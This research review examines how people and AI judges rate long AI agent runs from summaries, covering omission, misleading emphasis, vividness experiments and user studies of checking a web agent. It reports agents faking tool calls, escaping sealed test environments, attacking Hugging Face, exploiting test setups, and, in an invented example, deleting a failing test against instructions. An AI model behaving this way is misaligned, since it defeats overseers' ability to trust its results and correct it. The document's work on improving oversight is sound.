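# How raters rely on model-written summaries of long AI agent runs

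## Why long agent runs are judged from summaries

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. The software around the agent records each run as a trajectory, a full log of every message, stated thought, tool call and tool result in order. A rater, who may be a person or a language model acting as an AI judge, then decides how the run went. The rater's verdict may be success or failure, a score, a preference between two runs, or a flag that sends the run to someone for review.

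A rater can read the whole trajectory of a short run. But agents now work for hours and sometimes days, so raters often work from a summary instead. Here, "summary" means any condensed account that a rater sees in place of the full trajectory, whether a person or a model wrote it. The rater's verdict then depends on both what the agent did and how the summary describes it.

### What a trajectory holds, and how long it gets

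A coding trajectory typically starts with the user's task. The model then repeatedly writes some reasoning (its chain of thought), issues a command and gets the output back, such as a file listing or an error message. The files the agent produces are also evidence. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept all the code, data and intermediate outputs from agents working on 100 research tasks, because some failures become visible only when a reader compares these materials. For example, an agent's report may describe a method that, according to the logs, the agent never ran.

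*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examines one long run in detail. An agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, helpers that each take on a piece of the work. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them from the sub-agents. At roughly three words to four tokens and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it all.

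A model reads much faster, but its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 software tasks that take agents hours, lists windows of 197,000 to 1 million tokens for the systems tested. The paper-writing run would fill the largest of those windows about thirteen times.

Headline token counts can overstate how much text there is to read, though. The SWE-Marathon runs average 27.2 million tokens, and one reached 877 million, but most of that is repeated text, because the software sends the accumulated log back to the model at every step and the count includes every resend. The text that the models wrote makes up about 0.5% of the total, or roughly 150,000 tokens a run, and the tool results add to that. Many single runs therefore fit into a large context window. A model with a million-token window could read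 the whole of the longest of the 1,170 research records in *IdeaTrail* (2026), which is just under 256,000 tokens, but not the full collection, which is about 136 million.

The number of runs is as much of an obstacle as their length. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. A first pass looked for traces such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The seven runs at the center of the investigation each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Even much smaller collections are too large for people to review by hand. Fei and colleagues had 800 trajectories, averaging 92 steps, and considered expert annotation of all of them prohibitively expensive, so three experts labeled 50 and an AI judge assessed all 800.

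Ordinary users face a milder form of the same problem. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did most of their checking after their agents had finished, with tests, AI judges and tools that list the changed lines of code. They did not watch the agents work, but they noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as a run taking abnormally long.

### From the run to its consequences

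The process has four stages: a trajectory, a summary of it, a verdict on the summary, and some use of the verdict. Errors matter because of how the verdict is used. In training, verdicts become a reward signal, the number or preference that training pushes an agent to increase, so a mistaken verdict can affect what the agent learns. In monitoring, where a system reads agent activity to flag harmful or unwanted behavior, the verdict determines whether a person looks at the run. Verdicts on test runs also inform decisions about releasing a model.

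OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and then restored limited access. It argues that a sequence of actions may be impermissible even when each action is permissible, so monitoring also has to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Answering that requires considering the entire sequence, and a very long run usually has to be condensed first.

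A rater can sometimes ignore the record and judge only the finished product. SWE-Marathon, for example, scores the files the agent leaves behind, mainly with hidden tests, and disregards the commands that produced them. This works well when somebody can write the tests, but 70 of the 100 tasks in Fei and colleagues' collection have no computable target. Testing the product may also reveal little about what the agent did to other people's systems along the way.

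### The condensed views that raters get

The easiest way to review a run is to read the agent's own account, either its final report or the reasoning it stated as it worked. This takes no extra work, but the agent being judged wrote the account. Fei and colleagues point to failures that such a report does not reveal, including reported results that the agent's own code does not produce.

Step summaries keep events in order and reduce each step, or every few steps, to a line or two. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a similar format, with short summaries interleaved with the agent's steps, and found that participants missed small errors that had large effects.

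Alternatively, a second model can read the trajectory and write the account. If there is too much for one model to read, it has to delegate some of the reading, and the result is a summary of summaries. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked this way in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examines how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. So they used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, often with large nested trees of sub-agents. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages.

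The remaining kind is selected evidence with links back to the record. The Transect software places labeled phases of the run on a timeline, and a reviewer can go from any label to the turns behind it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules, without calling a model, to connect what the user asked for with what the agent did and what came back, and they keep a pointer to the source each time. A monitor then reads the linked record and picks out decisions that the user should verify, such as a cleanup step that risks deleting data the user wanted to keep. Links make it much easier to check whether the selection is good, though they don't guarantee that it is.

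### Where the verdict goes wrong

Some notation will help. Call the trajectory t, the summary S(t), and the rater's verdict on the summary J(S(t)). Let C(t) be the verdict that a careful reader of the whole trajectory would give. Then

error = J(S(t)) − C(t).

If 1 stands for a good run and 0 for a bad one, an error of +1 means the rater passed a bad run (a false acceptance), and an error of −1 means the rater failed a good one (a false alarm). Some of the error may come from the rater rather than the summary, since a poor rater would also misjudge the full trajectory.

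C(t) is a standard for comparison, and it can be wrong. Careful readers disagree. The three experts who labeled trajectories for Fei and colleagues needed five rounds of comparing and refining their categories to reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The record can also be faulty. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of their transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, though every successful case they found was a small and obvious test.

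Four different things can push J(S(t)) away from C(t).

Omission occurs when a summary leaves out a fact that would have changed the verdict. Suppose two runs differ only in that fact, so their summaries are identical. A rater who sees only the summaries has no basis for treating the runs differently, however clever the rater is. The format of a summary can cause omissions without anyone intending it. In the Transect case, an AI judge gave each of the lead agent's 580 outputs a single main label, and only two were labeled "Hypothesising". The agent may have hardly formed any hypotheses, or it may have formed them while doing something else, and the one-label rule left them out. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behavior was missing.

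A summary can also contain statements that the trajectory contradicts. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation made a number of errors that went unnoticed for some time. Asking the model again only partly helps. In the Transect case, Claude Opus 4.7 labeled every output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of outputs, but a model can make the same mistake all five times.

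A summary can also mislead through emphasis, when every relevant fact is present and true but the order, the tone or the space given to each leads the rater to weigh them badly. Wijk and colleagues complain that the reports they received often did not highlight the most important findings, and they worry that the summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning. Vividness is also a kind of emphasis. It means how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a description is, with the facts relevant to the verdict held fixed. Whether it changes verdicts is a question for experiments.

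The last problem is overreliance, where a rater fails to check a summary and accepts its account of a run when the trajectory would show it to be wrong. Laziness is not the only cause. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could, but short excerpts made little sense without the surrounding context, and they had to defer substantially to their analysis agents. Checking is also less effective against omissions than against false statements, because a false statement gives the rater something to look up.

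### A deleted test, described three ways

In this invented example, a shop asks an agent to repair its refund code until all 62 tests pass, and tells it not to change the tests. At step 212 of 400, the agent deletes the only test of partial refunds, which is failing because the code refunds the whole order when a customer returns one item. The agent never restores the test or fixes the code. At step 400 it runs the suite, and all 61 remaining tests pass. A careful reader would fail this run, so C(t) = 0.

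The plot is not far-fetched. With the help of an AI judge, Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 of their SWE-Marathon runs and found at least one action that looked like an attempt to exploit the test setup in 13.8% of them. No run earned credit that way, because the benchmark's defenses caught all 132 bypasses that the audit found in submitted work. A hidden copy of the shop's original tests would expose the deletion just as well. Suppose the rater has no such copy, only the shop's instructions and one of these summaries:

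- **Omitting:** "Over 400 steps the agent reworked the refund code and repaired its currency rounding. At the end of the run every test in the suite passed."
- **Flat:** the same two sentences, then "At step 212 the agent deleted a failing test of partial refunds, and it did not restore it."
- **Vivid:** the same two sentences, then "At step 212, with FAILED still glaring in red from the terminal, the agent wiped out the partial-refund test, and the test never came back."

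Assuming the agent repaired the rounding and the terminal prints failures in red, none of the three summaries contains a false sentence.

A rater can infer from the omitting summary that the suite passed at the end, but not that it was the same suite as at the start. Suppose that in an honest run t′ the agent fixed partial refunds and all 62 tests passed. The same summary would fit t′ equally well. A rater who passes both runs commits a false acceptance on t, and one who fails both raises a false alarm on t′. Asking for the number of tests at the start and end would help, because for t the counts are 62 and 61.

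The flat summary gives a rater enough to fail the run, because it shows that the agent broke an explicit instruction and that the passing suite is no longer evidence about partial refunds. The rater still cannot tell why the agent deleted the test, whether it disclosed the deletion in its final report, or whether partial refunds work now. These details wouldn't change a pass-or-fail verdict, but they would help a monitor decide how urgently to alert someone. A hurried rater might still pass the run because of the good news in the first two sentences.

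The vivid summary supports the same inferences as the flat one. The color of the terminal text is irrelevant to the verdict, and "wiped out" suggests an attitude that the log does not establish. If a rater gives the two summaries different verdicts, the difference J(S_vivid(t)) − J(S_flat(t)) comes only from the wording.

That difference is not always a mistake. If the rater would have skimmed past the flat sentence and passed the run, the red letters lead to the correct verdict. But if the shop no longer offered partial refunds and had instructed the agent to remove that test, all three summaries would still be true and a careful reader would pass the run, while the red letters would make the rater more likely to fail it wrongly.

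## Experiments on vivid evidence and verdicts

Decades before raters judged AI agents, psychologists studied whether vivid wording sways verdicts, sometimes using mock trials. A juror is in much the same position as a rater with a summary, because both must judge events they didn't see from an account someone else prepared. In a mock trial, an experimenter can reword that account without changing what it implies about guilt.

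Much of this research uses the psychologists Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness, which also includes closeness to the reader in space, time or the senses. Experimenters have to make an account more vivid without changing the relevant facts. Suppose a witness testifies that a driver stumbled on the steps of a bar. The experimenter can add the green paint on the steps and the song playing inside. Adding that the steps were icy would spoil the comparison, because ice could make a sober person stumble too.

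### Two mock trials

Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980), in *Judgmental Biases Resulting from Differing Availabilities of Arguments*, had mock jurors judge a drunk-driving case both immediately and after a delay. According to Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, vividness affected only the delayed judgments, when people had to rely on what they remembered.

Memory may explain that pattern. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) had proposed that people estimate how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. On this view, a juror who still has the evidence in front of them can weigh the dull arguments along with the vivid ones. Later, the vivid arguments come to mind more easily, so they count for more.

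Shedler and Manis (1986) tested this memory explanation with a custody case in *Can the Availability Heuristic Explain Vividness Effects?* Vividness affected both the arguments that people could recall and the judgments they made. This could happen because vividness improved recall, which then changed the judgment, or because vividness affected recall and judgment separately. Shedler and Manis used causal modeling to tell these apart, and according to Blondé and Girandola, it indicated that recall did not explain the effect on judgment.

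Vividness can change judgments in a mock trial, but the two experiments support different explanations of how. The custody result fits poorly with the memory account but doesn't refute it. Researchers can't randomly assign people to remember an argument, so the analysis has to infer the role of recall from correlations, and a noisy measure of recall would make that role look smaller than it is.

### The case against a general effect

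Before the custody experiment, Taylor and Thompson had reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982). They concluded that the effect, as studied so far, was "weak if existent at all". They blamed the mixed findings mainly on the loose and widely varying ways in which experimenters had made their materials vivid.

Six years later the same two psychologists, with Collins and Wood, suggested why people still believe in the effect. In their two experiments, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more than the dull ones did. If this is right, a rater finding a vivid summary compelling is poor evidence that its vividness changed anyone's verdict.

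Some experiments found the reverse. Frey and Eagly (1993) played people an editorial in either concrete or abstract language, and those who heard the concrete version agreed with it less. Frey and Eagly think this happened because vivid material can distract people from the point of the message.

Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants in total. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a more vivid or a less vivid message, then measured their attitude to its subject, their intention to act on it, or both. The table gives the average difference as d, the gap between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

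| Experiments included | Effect on attitude | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 [0.18, 0.43] | 0.39 [0.23, 0.56] |
| Without small samples | 0.22 [0.09, 0.34] | 0.32 [0.16, 0.48] |
| Without outliers | 0.17 [0.07, 0.27] | 0.22 [0.13, 0.31] |

A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that a random reader of the vivid message has a more favorable attitude than a random reader of the dull one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. With a d of 0.17, the figure is 55%.

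Estimating an effect on verdicts from an effect on attitudes requires further assumptions, such as that raters' impressions of an agent's run also follow a bell curve and that each rater passes the run if their impression is above some cutoff. Under these assumptions, if a vivid description of a fault lowers impressions by 0.31 standard deviations, a run that 50% of raters would have passed is passed by 38%, while one that 99% would have passed is still passed by 98%. An effect of this size would therefore matter mostly in close cases.

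Even the modest averages may be too high. Blondé and Girandola excluded experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving means and standard deviations, and most of those presumably found small effects. Their plots of effect size against precision are also lopsided, as they would be if small experiments with weak results tended to go unpublished. A statistical test for this lopsidedness gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.09, and they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion seems too confident, because both values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

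Roughly three quarters of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. "Vivid" covered twelve kinds of change, including photographs, sound effects and personal stories in place of statistics. Replacing a statistic with a story changes the evidence as well as the wording, so it doesn't test the effect of vividness alone.

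The experiments most relevant to summaries are those that compared concrete with abstract language. Three of these, with 288 to 445 participants each, found effects on attitude of 0.26 to 0.33. Collins and colleagues found an effect of −0.11 with 33 participants, and Frey and Eagly found one of −0.46 with 171. All but three of the 43 experiments in the meta-analysis were about health or consumer products, and neither mock trial appears in its table of included experiments. The meta-analysis therefore provides only indirect evidence about verdicts on someone's conduct.

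### Attention, memory and emotion

The proposed mechanisms lead to different expectations about when a vivid summary would matter.

If vividness works through attention, people notice the vivid sentence and skim the dull ones. The effect should then be largest when readers are hurried or have too much text, and it should nearly vanish when they read every line. A vivid sentence can also draw attention away from the sentences around it. For example, if a summary of the refund agent's run vividly described the repaired currency rounding but gave the deleted test only half a sentence, a rater might think mostly about the rounding and overlook the deleted test.

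Across 31 experiments on attitude, Blondé and Girandola found no significant support for the plausible idea, proposed by some researchers, that vivid details strengthen a message when they are part of its argument and distract people from it when they are not.

The memory account predicts that vividness will have little effect while the summary is still on the screen and a larger one after a delay, as in the drunk-driving case. Blondé and Girandola found larger effects in experiments where people recalled more of the message, and they read this as support for the account. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from eight experiments on attitude and four on intention, and it compares whole experiments rather than individuals. Each experiment also used its own message, so people may have recalled more in some experiments because the message contained more to recall.

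Emotion, such as alarm at a description, may sway a reader's judgment immediately, without any help from memory. If so, details that arouse no feeling, such as the green paint on the steps, should have no effect. This would fit the custody result, where recall did not explain the change in judgment, but so would several other explanations. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, treat ease of recall and emotional reaction as the key accounts of how laypeople judge risks, and note that nobody had systematically tested one against the other.

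Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and Explaining Vividness Effects in Attitudinal Judgments*, argue that the effect of vividness depends on how favorable the information that comes to mind is, so vivid praise should raise an opinion and vivid criticism should lower it. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, use the same idea to explain why so many experiments find no effect. If a vivid message brings favorable and unfavorable thoughts to mind in equal measure, they should cancel out.

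The pooled data offer some support. The effect on attitude was larger in experiments where people had more positive thoughts about the message, and larger for positive topics than for negative ones. But every experiment that Blondé and Girandola coded as positive had a commercial topic, and nearly all the negative ones were about health. The difference may therefore come from the subject matter, so it would be rash to conclude that vivid descriptions of an agent's successes sway raters more than vivid descriptions of its failures.

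### How often model-written summaries change the tone

In all of these experiments, a person chose the wording. When a language model writes the summary, it can make things sound better or worse than the source did, even if nobody intended that. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often this happens when models summarize product reviews and news interviews.

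An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), describes the method. Each model summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then labeled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The rate of framing change is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of their source.

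They also measured which parts of each source the summary emphasized. They split the source into thirds and scored how similar each third was in meaning to the summary. A summary counted as favoring early text if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Early text favored, reviews | Early text favored, interviews |
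|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The averages are 26.42% for changes of tone and 10.12% for favoring early text. The last two rows come from Alessa and colleagues' replies to their peer reviewers, who had asked about other models. Qwen and Gemma, the newer models, changed the tone of interviews much more often than the older ones. All six models are small or old compared with those used to summarize agent runs in 2026, whose rates may be higher or lower.

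Some of the measured changes are probably labeling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of the sources and, independently, 8% of the summaries, it would report a change in about 15% of pairs whose tone had stayed the same, which is roughly the rate measured for three of the models on reviews. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a review with mixed opinions is hard to label in both its full and summarized forms. Star ratings are also an imperfect standard. Still, a rate of 15% on this measure is hard to distinguish from noise, unlike a rate of 40%.

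The earlier version also reports the direction of the changes for the first four models in the table. Complete reversals were rare. On reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of all summaries for three models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. On interviews, models often turned negative sources neutral, and nearly as often turned neutral sources negative. The summaries did not consistently lean positive or negative compared with their sources, and on reviews the changes mostly made the sentiment milder.

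One peer reviewer objected that a change of emphasis may be reasonable editing, and that without human-written summaries for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models do worse than people. Alessa and colleagues answered that a summary of a review should keep the review writer's judgment, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. They conceded that they had not shown models to be better or worse than human summarizers. The paper's editor accepted the point about reviews but not the one about interviews, because summarizing would be pointless if every part mattered equally.

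A summary that favors early text could hide much of an agent's run. The refund agent deleted its test at step 212 of 400, which is in the middle third. One of the 18 remedies that Alessa and colleagues tried would help by summarizing the beginning, middle and end separately, giving each about a third of the space, and joining the results. But the summary could still omit a single important step. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an article about the study from the researchers' university, UC San Diego, reports that none of the 18 remedies worked in every case and that some made the models less reliable in other ways.

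### When people decide from the summary

Changes of tone matter only if they change what people do. Alessa and colleagues tested this in a shopping experiment with 70 people, who read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases, against 52% for people who read the originals. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

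The gap in purchase rates is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62% more likely, not 32% as the published abstract says. The reported chi-squared of 78 is larger than 70 people making one decision each could produce, so the test must have counted repeated decisions by the same people. If the two groups were equal in size, that value corresponds to roughly 660 decisions. The test treats those decisions as independent, which overstates the certainty, but the gap is wide enough that the finding probably holds anyway.

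A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. Among the four models with a breakdown, about 4% of review summaries had this error. If the 32-point gap held for all of those and the other summaries had no effect, the average effect over all reviews would be a little over one percentage point. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can mislead a buyer, but not that a typical summary does.

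The result also doesn't isolate the effect of framing. The comparison was between a full review and a short summary with the wrong tone, and a short, tidy text may make a product more appealing even if it keeps the criticism. Separating that effect from the effect of framing would require a group that read faithful summaries of the same reviews. The altered summaries also misrepresented the reviews, so the result is evidence about distortion, not about vividness with the facts held fixed.

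### From jurors and shoppers to agent runs

None of the experiments above varied the vividness of a trajectory summary, so we can't use them to estimate the size of any effect for agent runs. They do give some idea of where to expect one.

A rater usually gives a verdict with the summary still on the screen, much like the immediate judgments in the drunk-driving case, where vividness made no difference. The judgment is delayed when a reviewer reads many summaries before deciding which runs to escalate, or when a team discusses a run days later without reopening the record. The memory account would predict that vivid details have more influence in these cases. Attention is a concern when a monitor produces more summaries than anyone can read properly and raters spend their time on the striking ones.

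Raters also differ from the people in these experiments. About four fifths of participants in the pooled set were students. An engineer who knows what a deleted test implies may notice it without any emphasis, while a user who doesn't know may need the emphasis. Vivid wording can correct a verdict as well as distort it, so an experiment has to count false acceptances and false alarms separately.

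Such an experiment would start with runs that careful readers have already judged in full, some good and some bad. The experimenter would list the relevant facts of each run and write a flat and a vivid summary from that list. People who don't know the experiment's purpose would then check that both summaries support the same inferences. The vivid detail should describe a fault in some summaries and a success in others, because vivid successes could lead raters to accept bad runs. Each rater would see one version of each run, and half of the raters would give their verdicts a day later, without access to the summaries. If vividness changed only the delayed verdicts, the simplest remedy would be to let raters see the summary while they decide.

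## People checking a web agent's work from summaries

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) is closer to the problem of rating an AI agent than the studies of jurors and shoppers, who judged accounts of a crime, a dispute or a product. Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin of the University of Washington and five colleagues at Microsoft Research ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how well people find errors in a web agent's work. They varied how the interface organized a run but did not vary vividness, so the results are about omission, emphasis and overreliance.

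The agent was Magentic-UI, which can operate a web browser, run code and handle files.

### Live sessions with the agent

In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One side of the screen showed a text record with the task, the agent's plan, each action, a short summary of each group of actions, and the final answer. The other side showed the live browser and screenshots from earlier in the run. An icon beside an action opened the matching screenshot. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse consequential actions.

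Each participant ran three tasks at once, because the researchers wanted to see how people check an agent while their attention is divided.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetized file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes over four visits | 12 | 10 |

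These counts describe the person and the agent together. A wrong result means the agent made an error and the person didn't correct it. The person may have missed the error, or noticed it but been unable to fix it.

The pizza failure is a clear case of overreliance. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed all three items as added to the cart. The cart held only two, so the log's error was a false statement rather than an omission. The participant believed the log even though the cart was visible in the browser on the same screen.

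The aquarium failures were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

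Many participants read the final answer and opened the record only if the answer looked unlikely. This saves time, but it misses errors that produce plausible answers, such as an estimated ticket price. Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not on the official website and remarking that this rather defeated the point.

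The correct verdict was sometimes unclear. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough", though the task required all six. Others changed their goals after seeing partial results. A careful reader who knows only the original instructions could therefore judge a run a failure even though the user is happy with it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and should supervise them during the run. The participant who happened to be watching while the agent was on the aquarium's website is slight evidence for this. But eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran, and people who must watch an agent throughout lose much of its benefit. The other two studies therefore looked at review after the run.

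### Three ways to condense a run

For the next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays to replace the long text record as the main thing a rater reads. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the earlier live sessions. In this study, participants acted only as raters, deciding whether the answer from a finished run was correct.

The Flowchart design showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with a frame around repeated work such as looking up reviews for each of six hikes. The Citation design was a short text that gave the answer, its justification and a brief account of the process. Underlined phrases opened screenshots.

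The Specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. It didn't include an account of the run. If the task was to find the price of a train ticket for a Friday, one requirement would be a search limited to Fridays. If the task involved a museum membership, an assumption might be that the family didn't want guest passes.

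All three designs highlighted the relevant parts of screenshots, and raters could still open the full record. The tasks came from AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming questions that an agent has to answer by browsing. Each design had its own three tasks, of which the agent had answered two incorrectly and one correctly. Raters could answer yes, no or "insufficient information", and the first author decided before the analysis which tasks could acceptably receive that last answer.

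| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong outputs | Correct verdicts on right outputs | Correct verdicts overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 77% | 525 s |

On wrong outputs, raters did worst with the display that followed the agent's process most closely and best with the Specification, which followed the requirements most closely. But the comparison is weak because each figure for wrong outputs comes from only two tasks, and the tasks differed between designs. One unusually obvious error could account for the Specification's lead.

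Raters also spent about a third longer with the Specification. They opened the full record eight times with it, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation. One rater complained of having to "check the whole trajectory myself". The Specification may have helped partly because it was hard to follow on its own, so people went back to the evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether such difficulty makes people think harder.

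Raters' preferences were similarly mixed. On average they liked the original full record least, but those who also ranked the displays by how well each supported checking put the full record first.

### How a reasonable process hides a wrong step

Six of the 12 raters explained at least one mistaken acceptance by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." Another believed the answer because the steps seemed logical.

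The aquarium task shows why this reasoning fails. A flowchart of the run might read: open the aquarium's website, find the price of annual passes, find the price of day tickets, multiply by four visits, subtract. The plan is sensible, but a run that guessed the youth price could produce the same chart as one that found every price. Asking "would I have done it this way?" checks the plan, but the error is in how the run carried out one step. If the guess is $5 too low and the younger child gets in free, four visits would look $20 cheaper than they are, which is too small a difference to make the answer look odd.

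An account of the process helps raters when the agent skipped a step. One rater correctly rejected an answer because the chart of the agent's steps didn't include checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Such accounts are therefore better at exposing errors in the plan than errors in carrying it out. Raters don't know which kind of error a run contains, if any, so a chart that looks reasonable should raise their confidence only a little.

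The problem may be worse when the agent writes the account itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the stated plans, logs and final reports from 2,327 coding agent sessions, after reducing all three to sequences of action types, such as reading or writing files. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, although reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. The least orderly runs could therefore look orderly to a reader. The study compared only the sequences of actions, so it doesn't show that the reported results were false.

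Visible evidence could also reassure raters. Four raters mistakenly accepted the agent's work and justified their decision by pointing to the supporting material on the screen. Several raters didn't open every screenshot when a claim had more than one. The Specification had an advantage because it also showed what the agent had failed to find. One rater ranked it first for that reason and felt that the other two designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any."

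### A combined interface

The researchers then combined the parts that had worked into one interface and tested it on 12 new participants. Each person judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary Magentic-UI record and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong. They balanced the tasks across the two interfaces, which avoided the design study's problem of uneven tasks.

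The new interface kept the full record and added the list of requirements and assumptions. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted it. Clicking any of these took the rater to the relevant line of text or screenshot. Raters could also browse the web freely. They had about five minutes per run, then answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

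The effect sizes in the table are Hedges' g, which is the d used in the vividness experiments, corrected for small samples. A negative value for time means the new interface was faster.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | g [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all runs | 73% | 77% | 0.18 [−0.52, 0.94] |
| Time, all runs | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 [−1.95, 1.26] |
| Time, wrong answers rejected | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 [−1.54, 0.12] |
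| Confidence, wrong answers rejected | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 [−0.41, 1.23] |
| Confidence, wrong answers accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 [0.01, 1.88] |
| Confidence, right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 [−0.84, 0.35] |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary record and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that raters rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new interface, which accounts for the difference. In each condition, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. When raters found an error, they tended to find it about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but they didn't find more errors.

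The rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is the most worrying result, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from 11 verdicts in each condition, and the calculation treats them as independent, although some people probably gave more than one. The paper reports nine confidence intervals, and this is the only one that excludes zero, by 0.01. If there were no real effects, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one interval that excludes zero about 37% of the time. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment.

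Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's record even when it was false. If the record wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the interface displayed a green check mark. The researchers suspect that these marks contributed to participants' higher confidence. One participant said of the marks, "It just seems like it's 100% confident".

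This choice limits how far the results apply to other displays. The experiment tested whether people catch an agent's false claims when an interface organizes those claims neatly. In a working product, a separate model would probably fill in the marks. That model might not endorse some false claims, but it would also make its own mistakes.

People also focused on the parts that were easy to check. Nine of the 12 checked arithmetic, which can be correct even when the agent has used the wrong prices. Participants often did checks like this while missing an error elsewhere in the run.

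### From twelve raters to thousands of verdicts

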